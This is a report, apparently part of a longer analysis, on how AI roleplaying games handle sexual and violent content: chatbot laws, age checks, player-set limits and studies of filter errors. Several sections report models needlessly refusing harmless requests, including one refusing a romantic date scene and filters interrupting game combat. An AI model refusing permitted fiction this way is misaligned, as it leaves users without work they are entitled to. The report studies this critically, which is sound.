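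The rule about romance could apply to much milder text. If a bard sings a love song to a 15-year-old player's character, it isn't clear whether the bard has shown romantic interest in the child or only in the character, so a cautious studio would replace the song.

Other provisions would be awkward for any game outside the exemption. The chatbot must not claim to be human, which would make it harder to play a human character. By default, a child may chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the software must not carry memories from one conversation into the next. Only a parent can change these settings. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Studios therefore have a strong reason to keep their characters within the exemption.

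Neither act mentions profanity. A studio that filters swearing for children does so because of store ratings, parents or its own standards.

The new law deletes the earlier act's special duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own content duties don't begin until July. For those six months, it appears that neither act would contain a sexual-content rule specifically for minors.

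### Other laws that reach games

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All except Hawaii's exempt narrow uses, such as a limited feature of a video game. Nine of the twelve take effect in 2027.

The exceptions vary. The Washington State Legislature extended its exemption to any "gaming system or application" but kept the condition about sexually explicit conduct. An earlier version of Colorado's bill exempted game characters whose dialogue stays on the game, with no condition about sex. Under wording like that, a character could take part in a sex scene and stay exempt if the scene was part of the game.

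The laws also differ on what a non-exempt chatbot may write for a minor. *The Rest of the West*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), explains that California's 2025 act covers output directly stating that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, while Oregon's also covers output that suggests it. Washington goes further and prohibits "suggestive dialogue", which might include a barmaid winking at the player's character. FPF expects companies to moderate more cautiously because the phrase is vague.

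Connecticut comes closest to excluding minors. Tobey and colleagues explain that a company there may not offer a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. California's legislature passed a similar rule in 2025, covering sexually explicit interactions among other harms, but the governor vetoed it (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, 2025). A studio that relies on filtering would have difficulty with a rule about capability because the model behind the filter can still write prohibited scenes, so the studio would have to argue that the filter is part of the bot.

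Colorado's rules are more lenient. The state requires "technically feasible measures" against specified kinds of explicit sexual content for minors. Under regulations proposed in August 2026, the attorney general would consider how well a company's safeguards work and whether the company tested and monitored them. A studio that had measured its filter's error rates could present them as evidence.

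Congress was still considering several federal proposals in September 2026. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 as passed exempted text-only pornography from its age-check duties, so written sex scenes alone did not require a text game to check ages, but adding explicit generated pictures could. In Australia, industry codes have required age checks for some sexually explicit AI companion chatbots since March 2026, which could affect games with romantic companions.

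### False birthdays

The simplest age check asks for a date of birth, and a child can pass it by entering a false one. In 2022 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported that 32% of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account registered with an adult's age. That figure covers social media, but there is little reason to think that children are more truthful when they sign up for roleplaying games.

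Adam's Law requires companies to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that the phone's operating system will collect the user's age when somebody sets up an account and give apps only an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

Where that signal isn't available, such as when somebody plays in a web browser, companies will have to follow regulations that the attorney general is due to finalise by the end of 2026. Under the proposed version, companies could use facial age estimation, identity documents or cryptographic proofs of age, but could not rely on a user's own declaration.

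Oddly, the law accepts a declared birthday from a phone's operating system but not from a website. The phone's version is still an improvement, because a parent often sets up a younger child's phone and has no reason to lie, and the child then can't choose a new birthday for every app. It will do less to stop a 16-year-old who set up the phone alone.

### Errors in estimating age

Facial age estimation does not rely on a birthday, but it is imprecise. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six systems on several collections of photographs. On visa photographs, the best system was off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best system in a similar 2014 test.

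An error of that size matters near a cut-off of 18. Suppose a system's errors are normally distributed, are as likely to be too high as too low, and average 3.1 years in size at every age. Their standard deviation is then about 3.9 years. The table shows the results for two cut-offs.

| Estimated age needed to enter | 16-year-olds wrongly admitted | 22-year-olds wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30% | 15% |
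| 25 | 1% | 78% |

The figures are illustrative, because real systems may be more accurate for teenagers and may err in one direction. But the trade-off is the same as with a content filter's threshold. A cut-off high enough to stop nearly all 16-year-olds also stops most people in their early twenties.

Supporters of age checks can reply that a refusal needn't be final. A 22-year-old who fails the estimate can use an identity document to prove they are an adult, which a 16-year-old can't honestly do. In the example, the cut-off of 25 lets in only 1% of 16-year-olds, but it means asking many young adults for a document, and they may not be willing to show one to play a game.

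From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require operators to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate the age of account holders, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. Tobey and colleagues explain that Georgia requires age estimation only where it is proportionate to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features. Georgia's approach seems better suited to games because it would require careful checks for a game with explicit romance but not for a cartoon fantasy game without sexual content.

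### Privacy

The objection to identity checks is especially strong for roleplaying games because the stories are private. The 2021 security flaw in AI Dungeon exposed stories with usernames but no email addresses. If players had proved their ages with passports and Latitude had stored the details with their accounts, the same flaw could have linked players' sexual fantasies to their legal names.

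Duties that depend on a user's age can lead to excessive data collection even if the law doesn't require age checks. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* objected that the state's bill imposed extra duties once a company knew a user was a minor, but was vague about how to find out. The piece predicted that companies would either collect more personal information than they needed or restrict lawful services for everyone.

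The best reply to the privacy objection is that a game studio only needs to know whether a player is old enough, which it can learn without seeing a passport. The operating system's signal gives the game an age bracket, and a cryptographic proof can confirm that somebody is an adult without revealing anything else. Another company could also check an identity document, send the studio only the result, and delete the document. Players would still have to trust that company, but a leak at the studio would expose much less.

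Companies in California can also skip age checks by treating every user as a child. This avoids the privacy risks of those checks, but it puts adults under the same restrictions as children, which separating players by age was supposed to prevent.

### Shared devices

Even a perfect age check establishes only who opened the account. If a parent lends a tablet to a nine-year-old, the operating system will still report an adult user. In November 2025, the month Character.AI excluded minors, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said he let his six-year-old daughter use the app on his account under supervision.

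A supervising parent can judge whether a story suits a child better than anyone could from an age estimate, so that arrangement may have been safe. The risk is that a child will play alone on an adult's account. The game could ask for a PIN before opening a mature story and give each family member a separate profile, so that a child never resumes a parent's adventure. Asking for a face scan every time would be more secure but would annoy most families.

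Separate profiles work only if parents use them. Developers can help by making the children's version the default and requiring an adult to unlock the other. A parent who forgets to switch versions then gets a milder game, rather than leaving a child with the adult one. AI Dungeon already defaults to its strictest safety level.

Better age checks would not help adults who dislike sexual content. The AI Dungeon players who tried to mount a dragon and got a sex scene may all have been over 18. If so, an age check would have shown that the game was allowed to write the scene, but not whether they wanted it.

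## The case for letting players set their own limits

Some adults want sex scenes in a roleplaying game and others only want the adventure. Players know which they want, so some people think a game should ask them and respect the answer.

Supporters of player-set limits argue partly that private fiction harms nobody else. Bookshops sell adults novels full of torture and adultery without asking why they want them. A story one player writes with a model may have no other readers, so it is hard to say whom it could hurt. Dark stories can also help some players, such as one who used AI Dungeon to work through a childhood assault.

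Supporters also argue that a company can't know what will upset a particular person. In *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*, Stavropoulos describes a player who was trying to quit smoking and felt uncomfortable when a character smoked. Stavropoulos was in a terrible car accident. Cars don't bring back the trauma, but certain snowstorms do, and a company would be unlikely to filter out snow.

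### How tabletop groups do it

Tabletop groups can set limits without software. Many start with a discussion called session zero, which A5E Tools, a site of published game rules, compares to a job interview. The group discusses what the game will contain, so that people can object or drop out before the story starts.

Players may also agree on lines and veils. The game designer Ron Edwards introduced both in 2003 in *Sex and Sorcery*, a supplement to Sorcerer, according to *The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013* (White, 2020). A line keeps a subject out of the story, while a veil allows it but leaves out the details. If a player draws a line at torture, the villain never tortures anyone, but if the player only draws a veil, the villain can drag a prisoner into the cellar and the next scene starts the following morning. Edwards thought that in a group that works well,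 the most sensitive person should draw the line.

The Strong National Museum of Play's *Keeping the Adventure Fun for Everyone* points out that players can list their lines and veils anonymously, which saves them embarrassment. But people don't always know in advance what they will mind. Stavropoulos recalls a comedy game in which a player ruled out non-consensual sex and then had her own character attempt it. She had meant only that it shouldn't happen to her character. Lists can also exclude too much. A player whom White quotes complained that lists create "trenches", because groups avoid anything near a line and lose material that nobody would have minded.

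Stavropoulos created the X-Card for problems that come up during play. It is an index card marked with an X that sits in the middle of the table. Anyone who is uncomfortable can tap it, and the group edits out the content without asking for a reason. For the player who was trying to quit smoking, the game master could take away the character's cigarette. Stavropoulos told White that the idea came mainly from surveys of people who played at conventions, where they were often with strangers and game masters sometimes ignored their concerns.

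These tools are now common in tabletop rulebooks, but the evidence that they work is mostly testimony. Stavropoulos has seen people use the X-Card hundreds of times and recommends it, but he created it, so he isn't neutral. Haarman (2025) writes in *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games* that whether safety tools can limit harm "remains unanswered". In the same issue, Bowman and Hugaas review 105 articles, books, talks and other sources on psychological safety in these games, but they compare philosophies of safety and don't measure harm. They also warn of survivor bias, which could arise if people leave a group after its tools fail them and those who remain think the tools work well.

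The tools can also cause distress. Haarman describes a player who was triggered by the X-Card and lines and veils. A rule against discussing what just happened may painfully remind someone of being silenced by an abuser. This player's experience helped inspire the Luxton Technique, in which the group talks openly about traumatic material when it comes up.

### Lines and veils in software

Setting limits is in some ways easier for someone playing alone with a model. The X-Card helps people who are reluctant to object in front of others, but a solo player can undo a passage without embarrassment. However, a good human game master will notice when a player goes quiet, while a text game's model receives only what the player types.

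AI Dungeon's three safety levels are a crude way to set limits, since each player chooses one level for the whole account. Microsoft's *Putting You in Control of Your Gaming Experience* describes a similar system for messages between Xbox players, with four levels from Friendly to Unfiltered. AI Dungeon also has a separate setting for browsing published stories, because some players like to write sexual content but don't want to see other people's.

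None of these levels lets a player ask for "no cigarettes". A game could allow this by adding the player's own list of limits to the model's instructions and having a guard model check each passage against it. Veils would work too, with an instruction to end a scene before any sex is described. A button could serve as the X-Card, deleting the passage and letting the player say what should happen instead.

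The drawback of letting players set their own limits is that each limit adds errors. Suppose a player sets ten limits, and the check for each wrongly flags 1% of acceptable passages. If the errors are independent, the game will wrongly flag almost 10% of acceptable passages and have to replace them.

### Latitude's Walls Approach

Latitude moved towards this position after the 2021 revolt over privacy. It dates its post about the new policy to 2022 and gives the title as "Our Shift to the Walls Approach" in *What triggers the AI filter?*

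Latitude's policy for AI Dungeon restricts the model rather than the player. Latitude bars the model from writing content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Otherwise, players decide what happens in their unpublished single-player stories, within the safety level they have chosen. Latitude doesn't moderate these stories. If a story runs into the restriction, the player gets a message but isn't flagged, suspended or banned. According to AI Dungeon's guidebook, no human reviews the case.

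Blocking prohibited text without banning players prevents a repeat of the unfair bans of 2021, when players lost their accounts over text that the model had written. But someone who deliberately seeks prohibited text can keep trying, so this approach relies entirely on how well the blocking works.

Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* apply the policy to private and unlisted stories. Anyone with the link can read an unlisted story, so the privacy argument is weaker there. Latitude has also extended the policy to a newer product, Voyage. Its *Voyage Community Guidelines* prohibit creators from publishing explicit sexual content, whereas AI Dungeon allows it in published stories with an Unrated label.

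The barrier's scope is not entirely clear. *What triggers the AI filter?* gives the sexual exploitation of children as the only intended trigger, but Latitude's *What's the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* mentions a filter for "extremist content". Players who rely on the policy should be able to find a single definition.

Stories are private by default. Latitude encrypts them on its server and says that even its staff can't see them. Encryption protects players if somebody steals the stored files, but a model can't read encrypted text, so Latitude's software has to decrypt parts of the story on every turn. Players still have to trust the company, and a fault in the software that delivers stories could expose them. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* lists two exceptions to this privacy. Staff may read a player's text to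 provide support, if they have permission, or when the player submits it as feedback.

### Comedians and other writers

Professional writers have also objected to companies deciding what a model may write. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) held three-hour workshops with 20 comedians who already used AI in their work, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, answered questionnaires, and then discussed the experience for an hour.

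Comedians in a study by Mirowski and colleagues called the models' moderation a form of censorship. The models sometimes refused to write about particular demographic groups, and some comedians found that the software treated their own identities and material as a problem. Mirowski and colleagues argue that whether a joke is offensive depends on who tells it, where and to whom. The comedian has this information, which the model usually lacks, so a refusal replaces the comedian's judgement with a less informed one.

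The comedians' answers gave the models an average score of 54.6 out of 100 for supporting creativity, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. The score doesn't show how much damage moderation did, because all the comedians used moderated models and most also found the material bland. Mirowski and colleagues expected complaints about censorship and asked about moderation, which may have encouraged such complaints. The study used models from 2023, so it is also a poor guide to what models refuse today, but the argument about who should judge a joke doesn't depend on the model's age.

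Fiction writers have made similar complaints more recently. UChicago Computer Science describes an analysis of more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in generative AI. Users generally thought the tools were good at blocking obviously malicious content, but fiction writers complained that they also blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories. One user avoided the tool for fear of "triggering arbitrary warnings". People with a grievance are more likely to post about moderation, so these posts can't show how often innocent stories get blocked.

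The case for trusting a writer's judgement doesn't fully apply to players who want protection from surprises. Comedians and novelists usually know what they are trying to write and can cut a bad passage before an audience sees it, but a player reads each passage as the story unfolds.

### Children and shared games

Letting players choose is a poor way to protect children. A 12-year-old can easily claim to be 18 and select AI Dungeon's Mature level. Supporters can reply that they are defending adults' choices, and that a game can check ages as well. Children could also set some limits for themselves. For example, a game could let a child add a rule against spiders but allow only a parent to remove the standard restrictions.

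In a shared game, one player's choice affects everyone. AI Dungeon's promise not to moderate unpublished stories covers only single-player ones, and its community guidelines apply to interactions between players. To follow Edwards' principle, the software could apply the strictest level that anyone in the group has chosen and combine everyone's lines into one list. It needn't reveal who drew which line, although in a two-player game the players could work it out.

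The drawback is that one player who chooses the Safe level makes the game milder for everyone. The others may pressure that player to relax the setting, and a player who badly wants to join in may agree. Haarman discusses Giuseppe Femia's research on players who were so desperate to play that they put up with game masters whose behaviour they hated. Private settings would help, but they can't ensure that everyone consents freely.

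Players may not know that a model is writing part of their game. In *Adventurers and Algorithms*, Hirt and Lee analysed 326 comments on five Reddit posts about AI in tabletop roleplaying games. The main safety concern was whether game masters told players they were using AI. Hirt and Lee recommend adding AI to the consent surveys that some groups complete before play. Five posts are a small sample. Telling players about a model doesn't stop it from writing something upsetting, but players who don't know about the model can't object to it.

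### Services without restrictions

Some services have allowed much more than Latitude. In a Fortune investigation, *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) reported that a roleplay site called Chub AI offered more than 500 scenarios for sexual roleplay involving children. The site had built its chat service on Llama 2, Meta's open model. Meta's terms prohibited content that exploited children, but a company spokesperson gave Fortune no examples of action against violators.

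Chub AI's founder, who uses the name Lore, told Fortune that the site didn't moderate the text its users submitted for roleplay. Lore argued that if people were going to consume sexual material involving children, it was better that no real child was involved. This case is uncomfortable for people who want players to set their own limits, because the users had chosen the stories, which were fictional.

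One reply is that Chub AI displayed these scenarios in a public catalogue and charged for its chat service, so an argument about private stories doesn't justify what the site did. But that isn't a reason for Latitude to bar the same content from a private story.

To justify that, supporters need to show that such fiction could harm people other than the player, and the experts Fortune interviewed disagreed on whether it could. Jacob Appel, who directs ethics education in psychiatry at Mount Sinai, thought the services might protect real children, but said it was too early for firm conclusions. Paul Bleakley, a criminologist at the University of New Haven, feared they could make actual abuse more likely. Fortune's article gives no data that would settle the matter.

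Barring this content even from private stories is still reasonable, because the possible harm is grave and adults can write almost any other story without it. The main drawback is that the filter blocks some innocent stories by mistake. Latitude's policy keeps this drawback fairly small, because a mistaken block interrupts the story but players keep their accounts.

Companies may also influence the choices players make, so a limit set by a player is worth little unless the company has to obey it too. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University told Fortune that developers could fine-tune sexual chatbots to be addictive. A player might decide to keep romance out of a story and then meet a character trained to keep reintroducing it because romance sells subscriptions.

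Stricter rules at one company can send people to another that has none. Lore told Weiss and Sternlicht that Character.AI's refusal to allow certain things had prompted the creation of Chub AI. Some people who leave a restricted service want material no responsible company would supply, and a company shouldn't try to keep them. Others want an ordinary adult romance, and if they can write it on a service that bars abuse, they have less reason to move to one that allows it.

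## Can filters and trained models tell acceptable stories from unacceptable ones?

Players may give up on a game if its filter keeps mistaking ordinary adult romance for unacceptable content, or if its model was trained to be so careful that it writes villains too polite to be frightening. The four positions differ partly on how often such mistakes happen. Filtering works well only if filters can judge fiction accurately, and restricting the model works well only if training removes unsuitable scenes without changing the rest of the writing.

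### Mistakes in 10,000 passages

A filter with small error rates can still make many mistakes. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one studio's game generates 10,000 passages, of which 2% are unsuitable for the player. The filter catches 95% of the unsuitable passages and wrongly blocks 3% of the rest. A second studio uses the same filter but has restricted its model, so only 0.2% of its passages are unsuitable.

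| | Unrestricted model | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable passages | 200 | 20 |
| Unsuitable passages that get through | 10 | 1 |
| Correct blocks | 190 | 19 |
| Mistaken blocks | 294 | 299 |
| Share of blocks that are mistakes | 61% | 94% |

With the unrestricted model, the filter classifies 97% of passages correctly, yet most of the passages it blocks are acceptable. This happens because acceptable passages are so common that 3% of them outnumber all the unsuitable ones.

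Restricting the model protects players well, since only one unsuitable passage gets through instead of ten. But it does little to reduce mistaken blocks, because the number of acceptable passages stays about the same. The game blocks about one passage in 31 instead of one in 21, and nearly every block is a mistake. For mistakes to make up only half of all blocks, the second studio would need a filter that wrongly blocked only about 0.19% of acceptable passages.

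The second studio would do better to relax its filter. Suppose a more lenient threshold catches 80% of unsuitable passages and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. The filter would then miss four unsuitable passages and wrongly block about 50 acceptable ones, and both numbers would still be lower than the first studio's.

The example favors the restricted model, though, because it assumes the model itself makes no mistakes. If the model needlessly refused or watered down one acceptable scene in 50, that would add about 200 mistakes, and none of them would appear in the filter's log.

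Published accuracy scores can hide these problems, because researchers often test filters on collections with far more unsuitable text than a real service produces. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) notes that harmful content is rare in production, so its researchers oversampled flagged conversations and reweighted the results. Without reweighting, the filter in the example would have an F1 score of about 96% on a collection that was half unsuitable. On the first studio's passages, the same filter would score about 56%.

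### Television scripts

The most informative test of a filter on fiction used television scripts. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from synopses of 1,392 episodes from 100 popular American series. They ran these scripts, along with real scripts from 81 of the series, through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that scores text in 11 categories.

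The classifier flagged 18.6% of the GPT-3.5 scripts, 17.2% of the GPT-4 scripts and 69% of the real ones. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, a rating for programmes unsuitable only for younger children. Violence was the main reason. Among the GPT-3.5 scripts, fantasy scripts were about 12 percentage points more likely to be flagged, after allowing for age ratings and other genres.

The 69% exaggerates the problem for a game about fighting monsters, because the real scripts were much longer than the generated ones. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while generated scripts had about 576 in a pilot test, so a real script had roughly 20 times as much text in which a fight could appear. If the classifier had judged each real script in 20 independent pieces, flagging 6% of the pieces would have been enough to flag about 70% of the scripts.

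Nobody labelled the scripts by hand, so the audit can't show how many flags were wrong. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) treats the results as initial evidence of overzealous moderation. That is a fair criticism of the rule, but the classifier may have classified the scripts correctly. If it flags a beheading in *Game of Thrones*, it has correctly detected violence, and the mistake is applying a rule against violence to a series where violence is allowed.

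A studio could avoid many of these flags, because the endpoint returns a separate score for each category. Mahomed and colleagues inferred from the results that it flagged violence above a score of about 0.62, sexual content above 0.53 and sexual content involving minors above 0.24. A fantasy game could ignore the violence score and keep the other two. The audit therefore shows that OpenAI's default settings in 2023 were a poor fit for popular drama, but it is weaker evidence about whether a classifier with suitable settings can judge a story.

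The audit also found signs that the models themselves were toning stories down. When the prompt contained a long, scene-by-scene synopsis, the classifier flagged the prompt more often than the script GPT-4 wrote from it. Some of GPT-4's replies were refusals. The generated scripts also scored lower for sexual content than the real ones. A 576-word script has to leave scenes out, which could explain some of this. But if GPT-4 was dropping violent and sexual scenes in particular, its scripts were flagged less often partly because they left out what the prompt asked for.

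### Interrupted fights

One study observed content controls in a real roleplaying game. For *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*, Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025) built ChatRPG, a text game with an OpenAI model as the game master. Twelve players tried two versions. The first put all the instructions and the story into one long prompt. The second divided the work between a narrator and an archivist, which could each use software tools, for example to work out the damage in a fight. In both versions, the players had to fight and defeat an enemy.

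Jørgensen and colleagues compared two designs of a game, and players preferred the second. But they report that OpenAI's content filters significantly affected some players' experience, particularly in combat, by interrupting the game and restricting what players could do. They don't count the interruptions, and their ratings can't show how much the interruptions spoiled the game because they didn't compare it with an unfiltered one.

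It isn't certain that a filter caused the interruptions. In 2023, Mahomed and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned text whether or not the moderation endpoint would flag it. Jørgensen and colleagues expected the problem to ease because of changes to the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Some of the interruptions may therefore have been refusals by the model, which changing the filter wouldn't have stopped.

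Jørgensen and colleagues suggest running a model without a restrictive filter and adding safeguards designed for the game. The studio would then have to test those safeguards itself.

### Guard models and roleplay

Studios have little evidence of how accurately guard models classify stories. No published test seems to give error rates for these models on roleplaying game narration, and existing tests mostly use other kinds of text.

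*Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four guard models with six general-purpose language models on the same general texts. In one example, two of the general-purpose models flagged a harmless sentence in which somebody says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. A game for teenagers that used either model as its filter might block a gentle scene in which a young knight comes out to his father.

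Zaratiana and colleagues examined some of their small guard's errors by hand. It sometimes flagged harmless questions about romantic interest or family gatherings, apparently because it treated mentioning a sensitive subject as endorsing harm. This mistake is worrying for fiction, which is full of things the author doesn't endorse. They also found that many apparent errors were disputes about the labels. A guard's measured accuracy on love scenes would likewise depend on who decided which scenes were acceptable.

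Researchers have started to apply moderation categories to roleplay, though not to measure filters' mistakes. *Beyond Her* (2026) sorts conversations with AI companions using categories based on OpenAI's. It groups graphic violence with non-graphic violence, and sexual content about adults with sexual content about minors. Those classes may be good enough for a survey of risks, but a filter built on them couldn't block gore without also blocking sword fights, or block sexual content about minors without also blocking love scenes between adults.

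*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* uses real text from games, but its fragments and euphemisms were written by players, whereas a model usually writes complete sentences. A filter could do badly on one kind of text and well on the other.

### Tests written for children

Several benchmarks, or standard tests, measure whether models give children suitable answers. For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) wrote 299 questions that a child might ask about sex, swearing, drugs, danger and other subjects, and counted how often six models refused to answer. They repeated the test with four system prompts.

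OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of the questions with the first prompt, which described it only as a teaching assistant for children. It refused 56.2% with the second, which instructed it to help 12-year-olds with maths. The third prompt added an instruction not to answer anything irrelevant, and the refusal rate rose to 97.0%. The fourth added a reminder to keep answers safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old, and the rate fell to 89.3%.

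These results show how much instructions can matter, but a game can't use the most successful one. In a maths lesson, a model can refuse questions about kissing because they are irrelevant, without judging whether they suit a child. In a story about a princess and a frog, the kiss is central to the plot, so the model can't refuse it on those grounds.

It is also odd that all six models refused less often after the reminder about safety. They probably gave more gentle, age-appropriate answers instead, and the benchmark counts anything other than a refusal as a failure. The benchmark also has no harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

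The questions don't include requests for stories, although children make such requests. In chat logs from schools, Khoo and colleagues found that one pupil asked for a sexual story and another for a sexual haiku, and the chatbot wrote both.

Other benchmarks have similar limits. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) presents 200 adversarial prompts for the age groups 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. *CAREBench* (2026) tests only whether models refuse too little, using single prompts that don't come from real use.

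*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents a benchmark for ages 7 to 11 that would be a better template for a games benchmark. It includes harmless questions, and another language model judges the quality of each answer, so an unhelpful refusal lowers a model's score. When nothing indicated that a child was asking, 25.1% of the answers were refusals that offered no guidance. Telling the models the child's age raised scores by an average of 1.67 points on a five-point scale, and all 13 models improved.

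This suggests that a model may write more suitably for a child if the game gives it the player's age bracket. But answering a child's question about where babies come from is a different task from narrating a siege, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

### Needless refusals

Trained models also refuse harmless requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections in August 2026. Several of the collections consist of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older collection, 6.2% to 32.8% in OR-Bench-Hard, and 15.2% to 45.2% in the newer FalseReject.

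An ordinary player would meet fewer refusals than the last two ranges suggest, because the prompts in those collections were chosen as likely to confuse a model. Still, requests made for fiction often look dangerous, as when a player planning a scene asks how to poison the duke's wine.

Jordan also distinguished the model's written refusals from blocks by the provider's classifier, which checks prompts before or while the model answers. This allows a rough comparison between filtering and training.

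| Model | Harmless prompts blocked by classifier | Harmless prompts refused by model | Harmful prompts stopped by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 6.2% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 25.9% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 32.8% | 98.4% |

The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench-Hard and the harmful ones from HarmBench. Most of Opus 5's mistaken refusals came from a classifier, while GPT-5 mini had no classifier blocks. Yet the two models stopped almost the same share of harmful prompts and a similar share of harmless ones. Haiku 4.5 stopped more of both. Gemini 3 Flash had few classifier blocks, and it refused only 7.0% of the harmless prompts but also only 82.2% of the harmful ones.

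The comparison gives no reason to think either method is inherently better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. How strict the company chose to be seems to matter more. But the models come from different companies, the classifier mostly judged requests rather than finished text, and the prompts aren't stories, so the result might not hold for a game.

Studios can't reliably count a model's refusals by searching for stock phrases. Across all the prompts, Jordan measured a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini with such a search, but 20.9% when other models read the replies, because GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. The same search undercounted Opus 5's refusals. The method probably worked better on older models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording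 more and give reasons for refusing.

Explaining a refusal is kinder to a chatbot user, but it can interrupt a story even more than a stock phrase does. If a player asks a bard for a love song, a paragraph on why the model can't write one takes longer to read and is no more useful.

Romance seems particularly hard to get right. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) tested models with 20 roleplay requests, ranging from planning a romantic date to explicit sex. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20, including the date, which AI Dungeon would allow in a story rated Teen. Another model responded unpredictably to similar moderately sexual requests, sometimes with explicit content. Neither model would be good at narrating a teenage romance. Both are now old, so the test is better evidence that the problem can occur than that it is common today.

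### Polite villains

Safety training may also affect scenes that the model doesn't refuse. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model deducted points for lines and actions that didn't fit the character. Average scores fell from 3.21 for heroes to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains.

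In one scene, two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with shoving and physical threats. That is bad characterisation, and arguably worse for a young child than the quiet scheming it replaced.

Yi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. But they compared different finished models, not the same model before and after safety training. Part of the reason might be that villains are rarer in the text models learn from. They made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection from which Yi and colleagues drew their test. Rarity can't fully explain the low scores, because selfish characters made up 27.5%, slightly more than heroes, and the biggest drop in scores came between flawed characters and selfish ones. Scheming may also be harder to write, since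 the model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants to hide.

In a more controlled test, *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on roleplay dialogue and varied the share spoken by villains from 0% to 50%. As the share rose, the model played characters better but scored worse on safety. This shows that the two goals can conflict in training, although the paper tested adding villains, not removing anything.

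Neither study is about sex or swearing. A villain can lie to the king without sex or profanity, so a studio that restricts only those may still be able to include villains. Ley and colleagues' test offers some support for this, because suppressing sexual words barely changed the rated quality of the writing.

### Loss of variety

Training can also make stories more alike. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on preferences often concentrates a model's probabilities on a narrow set of preferred replies. If the people choosing between two openings usually prefer the familiar one, the model may start every adventure in the same setting, such as a tavern. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) examines how training after pretraining narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles in generated fiction. It cites earlier work that traced recurring names, settings and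 professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text.

This loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were too varied for the task and that ordinary fine-tuning could correct either too much or too little variety, although it also notes that preference training reduced variety in earlier studies. Developers can also restore some lost variety. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to switch, within a passage, between the freer style of a model without this later training and the obedience of a model with it. This increased variety of meaning by about 48% for Llama 3.1 8B.

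These studies support the case against restricting the model only indirectly. The training they examine also teaches a model to follow instructions and write the kind of answer people prefer, and an unrestricted model that a studio rents has usually had that training too. The studies don't measure how much variety a model loses when the only change is that it stops writing sex scenes.

Players have noticed both kinds of mistake. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied Reddit posts by users of Character.AI. A small group complained that characters turned conversations sexual without being asked, but far more complained of too little sexual behaviour. Users generally believed that stricter filtering had made the characters less creative and worse at following a plot. The comedians in Mirowski and colleagues' study believed much the same about moderation in their own work. The Character.AI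 users may be right, but they can't tell whether a duller character results from a filter, a newly trained model or a cheaper one.

### The missing comparison

Of these studies, only the ChatRPG study looked at a model narrating a game for real players, and it didn't count errors. The Roblox study used real text from games, but players wrote it. The others used television scripts, characters from books, general text, or single questions and requests. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a filter and a restricted model on the same game.

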